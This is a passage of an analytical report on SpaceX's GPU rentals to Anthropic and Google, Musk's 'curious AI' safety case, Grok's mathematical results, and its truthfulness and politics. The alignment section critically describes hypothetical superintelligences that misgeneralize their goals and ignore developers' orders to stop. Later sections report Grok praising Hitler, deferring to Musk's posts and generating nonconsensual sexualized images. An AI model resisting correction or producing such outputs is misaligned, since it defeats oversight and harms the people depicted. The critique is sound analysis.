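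While GPUs are scarce, SpaceX could probably find new customers for some of its own quickly. Replacing all the rent would be harder, since few companies can spend $3.1 billion a month on computing.

Anthropic will have to grow quickly to afford that. According to Forlini, it had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing from all its suppliers. At the full October rate, it would pay SpaceX alone $9.3 billion a quarter.

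Anthropic is also arranging alternatives through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which it plans to lease computing capacity in data centers that partners will set up and manage. Forlini puts the rent over the five-year lease at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Anthropic says it expects these data centers to provide a growing share of its computing. They could eventually replace SpaceX's, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that the SpaceX agreements can end before the replacements arrive. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to stay through the first half of 2027, even though it describes such short-term capacity as more expensive.

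### How much is left for Grok

SpaceX says that it has enough computing power for its own models and its customers. By a rough calculation from public figures, the GPUs that Anthropic signed for in May would have been 62 percent of the 832,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch had estimated for the two sites in early April. SpaceX then added GPUs quickly, and Anthropic's June share fell to 37 percent of Epoch's estimate for that month. Including Google's GPUs, 57 percent was rented or promised.

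The October agreements are harder to assess because the number of GPUs isn't public. Anthropic's monthly fee will rise by about $1.85 billion. At Google's price, that would pay for another 221,000 GPUs, which is close to the 220,000 GB300s in the third phase of Colossus 2. The match may be a coincidence. But if Anthropic is renting about that many, it and Google will together have about 1.35 million H100 equivalents, or 77 percent of what Epoch estimated for both sites in late November.

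Grok would then have about 400,000 H100 equivalents, fewer than the 554,000 that Epoch estimated for xAI's sites in January. SpaceX could spend tens of billions of dollars on data centers in 2026 and end the year with less computing power for Grok than it had at the start.

This estimate could be too pessimistic, because Anthropic may be paying more per GPU than Google and SpaceX is still adding capacity. Musk's target is more than a million GPUs at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, according to IT之家. If SpaceX reached that target, the two customers would have about half of the total. But Epoch's late November figure for Colossus 2 is equivalent to roughly 580,000 GB200s, so SpaceX would have to install more than 400,000 GPUs in about five weeks.

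Even 400,000 H100 equivalents would be enough to train a strong model, judging by what Anthropic has said about its own training runs. But that amount would leave less computing power for Grok's users and for experiments, especially while SpaceX is working on Grok 5.

### Spare chips or a separate business?

Skeptics see the rentals as a sign that Grok can't make good use of the data centers. Morningstar wrote that if Grok were SpaceX's main advantage, "Anthropic would be the last company renting the servers that train it". SpaceX's own description of the deal in May, as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", supported this view, but the June version changed the phrase to "a portion of the compute capacity". SpaceX was preparing to sell shares and would not want investors to think it had built a huge data center it didn't need, though that may not be why it made the edit.

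SpaceX's defenders see renting out the data centers as a good business that pays for expansion. Fortune (2026) calculated that the original Anthropic and Google deals would bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. In the defenders' view, SpaceX earns money on GPUs until it needs them, then takes them back. According to the June prospectus, the agreements let SpaceX reassign the capacity to its own projects, and Musk said the short notice period was SpaceX's idea.

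The skeptics seem right about the spring of 2026, when Grok didn't have enough users to fill the GPUs with inference and SpaceX had a newer site for training. The GPUs weren't necessarily idle, though. Even if SpaceX could have found work for them, Grok was very unlikely to earn as much from them as Anthropic's original fee of $15 billion a year, which was almost five times the AI segment's entire revenue in 2025.

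By autumn, spare capacity no longer fully explained the rentals, because SpaceX was preparing new GPUs for outside customers and apparently expected those customers to pay for them. Its agreements with Anthropic had also more than doubled in value.

The later contracts also weaken the argument that SpaceX can take the GPUs back whenever it likes. Under the June terms, either company could have given notice from about August. By October they had agreed to wait until January and March 2027, so SpaceX gave up the chance to reclaim those GPUs while it was still training Grok 4.8 and Grok 5. It may have accepted this because Anthropic wanted more certainty before renting so much more. At Google's price, reclaiming 100,000 GPUs to train Grok for three months would also cost SpaceX about $2.5 billion in lost rent.

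The rent pays for only part of SpaceX's expansion. At the full October rates, Anthropic and Google would pay SpaceX about $12 billion a quarter. SpaceX told investors to expect capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The full rent would cover about a third of that before any operating costs. The fourth-quarter rent will be lower because Anthropic doesn't expect to reach the full rate until December.

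Renting also helps a competitor in ways that SpaceX's accounts don't show. Anthropic uses the GPUs to serve paying customers whom xAI wants for Grok, and the revenue helps it develop the next Claude. SpaceX might be right to accept this, since Anthropic would probably have rented GPUs from someone else. xAI raised the Series E partly to catch up with companies like Anthropic, but by the end of 2026 SpaceX was earning more from renting GPUs to Anthropic than from Grok.

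## Computing power and the mission of understanding the universe

xAI said in January that part of the $20 billion would pay for research toward "Understanding the Universe". By December, mathematicians had used Grok to find a few modest results, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic had settled problems that were decades old. Musk has also argued since 2023 that an AI built for this mission would be safe for humanity, a claim with serious gaps.

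### From TruthGPT to SpaceX's mission

Musk said on Fox News in April 2023 that he was working on an alternative to ChatGPT called TruthGPT, which would seek "maximum truth" and "the nature of the universe", according to The Decoder (2023). He thought this would also make it safe. He argued that people respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them, and that an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of it.

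In July 2023 Musk and xAI's founding team introduced the company in a live audio discussion on Twitter. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk wanted to make its models "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". xAI's own summary of the talk, copied in the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, describes truth seeking as reducing the error between what you think is true and what is actually true. According to CMSWire, Musk also said that nobody can call a system artificial general intelligence until it has solved at least one fundamental question.

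After the merger, understanding the universe became one part of a broader mission. In its June 2026 prospectus, SpaceX combines it with settling other planets and spreading "the light of consciousness" beyond Earth. The company defines truth seeking as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence, logic, data and reasoning from first principles.

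The definition describes an effort but includes no way to measure success. SpaceX adds that its goal is to explain what the universe appears to be doing "as accurately as current knowledge allows", which a good encyclopedia could do without containing any new discoveries.

Musk emphasized safety in 2023, but in the prospectus SpaceX lists its truth-seeking model among its competitive strengths. The company argues that access to about 350 million posts a day makes Grok's answers more truthful. Those posts can include reports of events from an hour ago, but they also contain rumors, jokes and propaganda, so Grok still needs a way to identify the true ones.

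### Why Musk thinks a curious AI would be safe

Musk told the 2023 audience that he would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if he could. He didn't think a pause was realistic, according to the quotations in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). The rest of his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence, so it is better to build a safe one than to stay out of the race.
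2. Developers can train an AI whose main goal is to understand the universe.
3. That AI will find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.
4. It will protect what it finds interesting.

If all of this is true, a curious superintelligence will be "pro-humanity", as Musk put it. He prefers this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worries that an AI trained to be good also learns what being bad looks like, and could turn bad. Researchers call this the Waluigi effect, after the evil counterpart of the video game character Luigi.

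The step from interest to protection is the weakest. Astral Codex Ten points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn enough about happy people and move on. Musk's own comparison has the same problem. People find chimpanzees interesting, but they have also experimented on them and cut down their forests, and chimpanzees are now endangered.

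*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence that valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths. It could produce more truths by using the land and energy that support a city to run computers or telescopes.

The AI might not find people especially interesting. Under some mathematical definitions of complexity, random noise is more complex than a person, and an AI that had learned such a definition might prefer the noise.

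Developers also can't write a goal into a language model. They reward behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that is rewarded for exploring jungles and distant moons, and learns to value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. It would do well in training, but once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system so that there was nothing left in it to be uncertain about.

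Every AI company has this problem, but curiosity could make a mistake harder to correct, because an AI that only follows its curiosity, unlike one that follows orders, has no reason to stop when its developers tell it to.

Truthfulness doesn't solve this, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal. For example, a doctor and a poisoner both need to know a drug's lethal dose.

Musk's concern about whose morality to use is better founded. Astral Codex Ten raises it too, and warns that giving an AI exactly our current values could prevent moral progress. But if Musk made curiosity the AI's goal, he would also be choosing on everyone else's behalf.

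Critics dispute the claim that it is better to build than to stay out. According to TIME, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in April 2023 that a major new developer would probably increase competitive pressure, which can lead companies to sacrifice safety. Musk was still explaining in August 2026 why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, was not persuaded.

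xAI trains Grok to answer questions, write code and follow instructions, much as other companies train their models. Grok isn't the AI that Musk described, so looking at Grok can't settle the argument.

### What GPQA Diamond can show

SpaceX connects its data centers to the mission by arguing that more computing power leads to better reasoning, which leads to discoveries. The company says that for complex tasks, computing power is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence".

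Grok's progress in 2026 only partly supports the first step, because better methods and data also mattered a great deal. xAI also offered a Heavy version of Grok 4 that used extra computing power on each answer by running several agents in parallel and comparing their results, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*.

SpaceX's main evidence of Grok's scientific ability is the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts wrote the questions to be difficult even for people with a search engine, and random guessing gives a score of about 25 percent. SpaceX says Grok matched the best models within two years of its first release, faster than other leading companies had reported.

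That comparison favors a company that starts late. OpenAI and Google had to develop methods that nobody had tried, while xAI began in 2023 with published research to build on and a founding team that included people from both companies. Grok's quick rise was an achievement, but xAI's skill at catching up doesn't show that it would pull ahead.

The test also has only 198 questions. If a model gets 88 percent of them right, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points in either direction, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

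A high score shows that a model knows a lot of advanced science and can combine facts to answer a question, which is useful to researchers. But the person who wrote each question already knew the answer, and the model only has to pick it from a list. A scientist has to find a question worth asking, work on it without knowing the answer and notice when a promising result is wrong, so a model could answer every question about the rotation of galaxies correctly and still be no closer to explaining dark matter.

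### Mathematical results found with Grok

The best-documented discoveries made with Grok are in mathematics. In *Grokability in five inequalities*, Ivanisvili and Xie (2026) report five results that they obtained in conversations with Grok and checked themselves.

One concerns the surfaces of convex shapes, which have no dents, in spaces with many dimensions. Their "Gaussian perimeter" measures surface area, giving more weight to the parts near the center. Mathematicians already knew that the largest possible value in *n* dimensions grows like a constant times *n*^(1/4), but not what the constant is. A construction from 2003 showed that it is at least 0.287. Ivanisvili and Xie raised this to 0.313, an improvement of about 9 percent, though the true value could still be as high as 0.59. Grok worked through the 2003 argument, supplied some missing proofs and chose better parameters, but didn't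 find a new approach.

Another result gives an exact answer. Take an even number *n* of fixed values, at least four, give a random half of them plus signs and the rest minus signs, and add them up. The average absolute size of the sum is always at least this fraction of its root-mean-square size:

√((*n* − 2) ÷ (2(*n* − 1)))

No larger fraction works. With the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the sum is 2 or −2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. Its average absolute value is 0.667 and its root mean square is 1.155, so the ratio is 0.577, exactly what the formula gives for *n* = 4.

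The other three results are smaller. Some experts already knew one of them but hadn't published it. Another raises the lower bound on a constant from 1.28 to 1.2802, and the last follows from that improvement. Ivanisvili and Xie call the change "not particularly substantial", but Grok found it within minutes, while the previous record had taken about 20,000 hours of processor time. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound on the same constant from 1.5098 to 1.5053.

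In July 2026 xAI announced that Grok 4.5, working inside a research agent called Capy, had helped find a counterexample to Graffiti Conjecture 284. Kalak reported in *Grok 4.5 helps disprove 30-year-old mathematical conjecture* that this took minutes. The conjecture is about graphs, which are networks of dots and lines. It had been open for about 30 years, but that doesn't mean many mathematicians had tried to solve it, because a computer program called Graffiti had generated it along with hundreds of others.

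### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found

Rival models solved much better-known problems. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an infinite family of better arrangements. Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

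OpenAI later published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which includes solutions to several other Erdős problems. One of OpenAI's models also proved a 1970s conjecture about graphs, with a proof that the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon found surprisingly short, according to Scientific American.

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns when polynomials can reverse a transformation made by other polynomials. It had been open since 1939, and mathematicians verified the counterexample by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

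These results are much more important than the ones found with Grok. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI and Anthropic employ mathematicians who use their models on hard problems, while Ivanisvili and Xie are university researchers who talked to a chatbot. But xAI had enough GPUs to make a similar effort.

A famous result may not bring a new kind of understanding. OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem by applying known tools in an unexpected place. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said it "did not invent something fundamentally new." In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several experts said that proving Erdős right would have been much richer mathematically than finding a counterexample.

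*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 200 randomly chosen conjectures from recent papers. Each conjecture got up to three attempts, with a stronger model each time. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, 84 percent of which passed a check by another copy of the model. About 60 percent of the counterexamples that passed in the first two attempts were ones that a specialist would routinely try. Some, such as a graph with a single dot, worked only because the conjecture's author had forgotten to state a condition that would exclude them. The third attempt produced more inventive counterexamples.

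This supports the idea that better reasoning brings better discoveries, but it doesn't show that the search itself needs a gigawatt of GPUs. In each attempt, the median cost per conjecture was between $0.41 and $1.71. At those prices, three attempts at a million conjectures would cost about $3 million, less than SpaceX's AI segment spent on buildings and equipment in an average hour in the third quarter. The large clusters matter mainly for training the model beforehand.

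Mathematics also suits computers unusually well, because a proof needs only reasoning and checking. Many questions about the universe also require observations or experiments, which more GPUs can't replace. None of the results found with Grok comes close to the fundamental question Musk set as the standard in 2023.

### Has Grok been truthful?

In July 2025, six months before the Series E, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed instructions that its software sent to the model on X, not the model itself. For 16 hours, the instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. During that time, Grok repeated the views of extremist users. xAI removed the instructions and published the new ones.

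The explanation is plausible but not very reassuring. If it's right, a few sentences were enough to make Grok praise Hitler, even though xAI had spent an enormous amount of money training it to seek the truth.

That same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects. Simon Willison, a software developer, saw it do this when asked about Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said that when Grok was asked for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI doesn't have one and looked up what Musk or the company had said. Musk's posts are evidence of his own opinions, so a search for the truth about a war shouldn't begin with them.

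xAI again changed the instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a version that tells Grok 4 to "Trust your own knowledge and values", even if search results describe Grok differently. It also tells the model to reject any vulgar statements of its own that turn up in a search.

Mistakes matter more because people use Grok to check facts. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that X users mostly ask it for information or verification. Volunteers on X also write corrections called Community Notes, and the site displays some of them. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about, and 84 percent had no note of any kind. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds. When a note appeared, it typically came more than seven hours after the first question to Grok.

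Those figures measure Grok's speed and reach, not its accuracy. Grok can also usefully tell readers that a post is accurate. Community Notes can't, because it never displays notes that confirm a post, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them.

### Grok's politics

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence on Grok's political leaning as mixed. It cites some tests in which Grok leaned left, like most models, and another in which it was the only one of eight models to lean right.

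*PoliticsBench* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), Grok averaged about −8, while the other seven models scored between 19 and 39. A model can average near the center by taking strong positions on both sides, and Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that its average was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election and found that Grok leaned right on several issues.

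| Proposition | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Permit life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |

xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that the company presents as less biased than Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared 1,614 biographies of American politicians in the two encyclopedias. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's article read as if a more conservative author had written it. For Democrats, this was true only about half the time. The pattern wasn't simple favoritism toward one party, because Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians further left as well as the most conservative ones further right.

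These results weaken Musk's case for truth seeking as an alternative to choosing an AI's morality. Grok has taken positions on moral questions, and xAI's training and instructions helped shape them. The results don't prove that Grok is less truthful than other models, because whether a country should imprison teenagers for life is partly a question of values, and evidence alone can't answer it.

### The sexualized images

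After the outcry in January over sexualized images of real people, xAI limited some of Grok's image features to paying users, then said mid-month that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. According to The Jerusalem Post, the restrictions seem to have slowed the abuse without stopping it. Reuters found in February that Grok was still producing sexualized images of people.

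In March Musk said that users of the image generator, Grok Imagine, could make anything that an R-rated film may show, according to a PC Gamer article on SpaceX's disclosures. This rule doesn't address the main complaint, which is about consent, because actors in a film have agreed to appear in it.

Authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and elsewhere opened investigations. SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). SpaceX also set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in lawsuits, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). That is about a tenth of what its AI segment spent on research and development in 2025.

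SpaceX also warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could lead to "misinformation or deceptive outputs", according to Gizmodo. The warning is awkward for a company that sells Grok as truth-seeking, but it isn't an admission that the modes deceive people, since companies list many risks that never happen.

A commitment to truth wouldn't have prevented the images, because it doesn't cover what a model may do to people without their consent. xAI had to add a rule against a particular kind of harm. Such a rule is close to the approach Musk rejected in 2023, when he objected to telling an AI "this is good, and that's not good".

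### How much of the spending went to research?

The nearest figure for spending on scientific work in SpaceX's accounts is the $5.1 billion that its AI segment spent on research and development in 2025. In accounting, research and development includes work on new commercial products, so the figure covers coding tools and image generators as well as any work that might help scientists.

SpaceX's plans for the AI business are mostly commercial. They include earning more from consumer subscriptions and X, selling to companies and governments, and building more data centers and chips. The company estimates a $26.5 trillion market for AI, of which $22.7 trillion is software for businesses. The rest is infrastructure, consumer subscriptions and advertising.

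Anthropic and Google also rent much of the computing capacity. The remaining GPUs have to run Grok for its users and train models for coding and office work, so only part of their capacity can go to scientific research.

xAI's best defense is that nobody can separate these uses completely. OpenAI's unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model, and training that makes Grok better at programming may also make it better at mathematics. Paying customers can fund that training. This makes the share that supports research impossible to calculate, but it doesn't make it zero.

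The known results from Grok needed very little of the money directly, since mathematicians found most of them by talking to an existing product. Nearly all the spending seems to have gone to commercial models and capacity for customers, with scientific discoveries as an occasional by-product. SpaceX's GPUs may have contributed more to mathematics through Anthropic than through Grok. Anthropic was already renting them when Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, though that work may have run in another company's data center.
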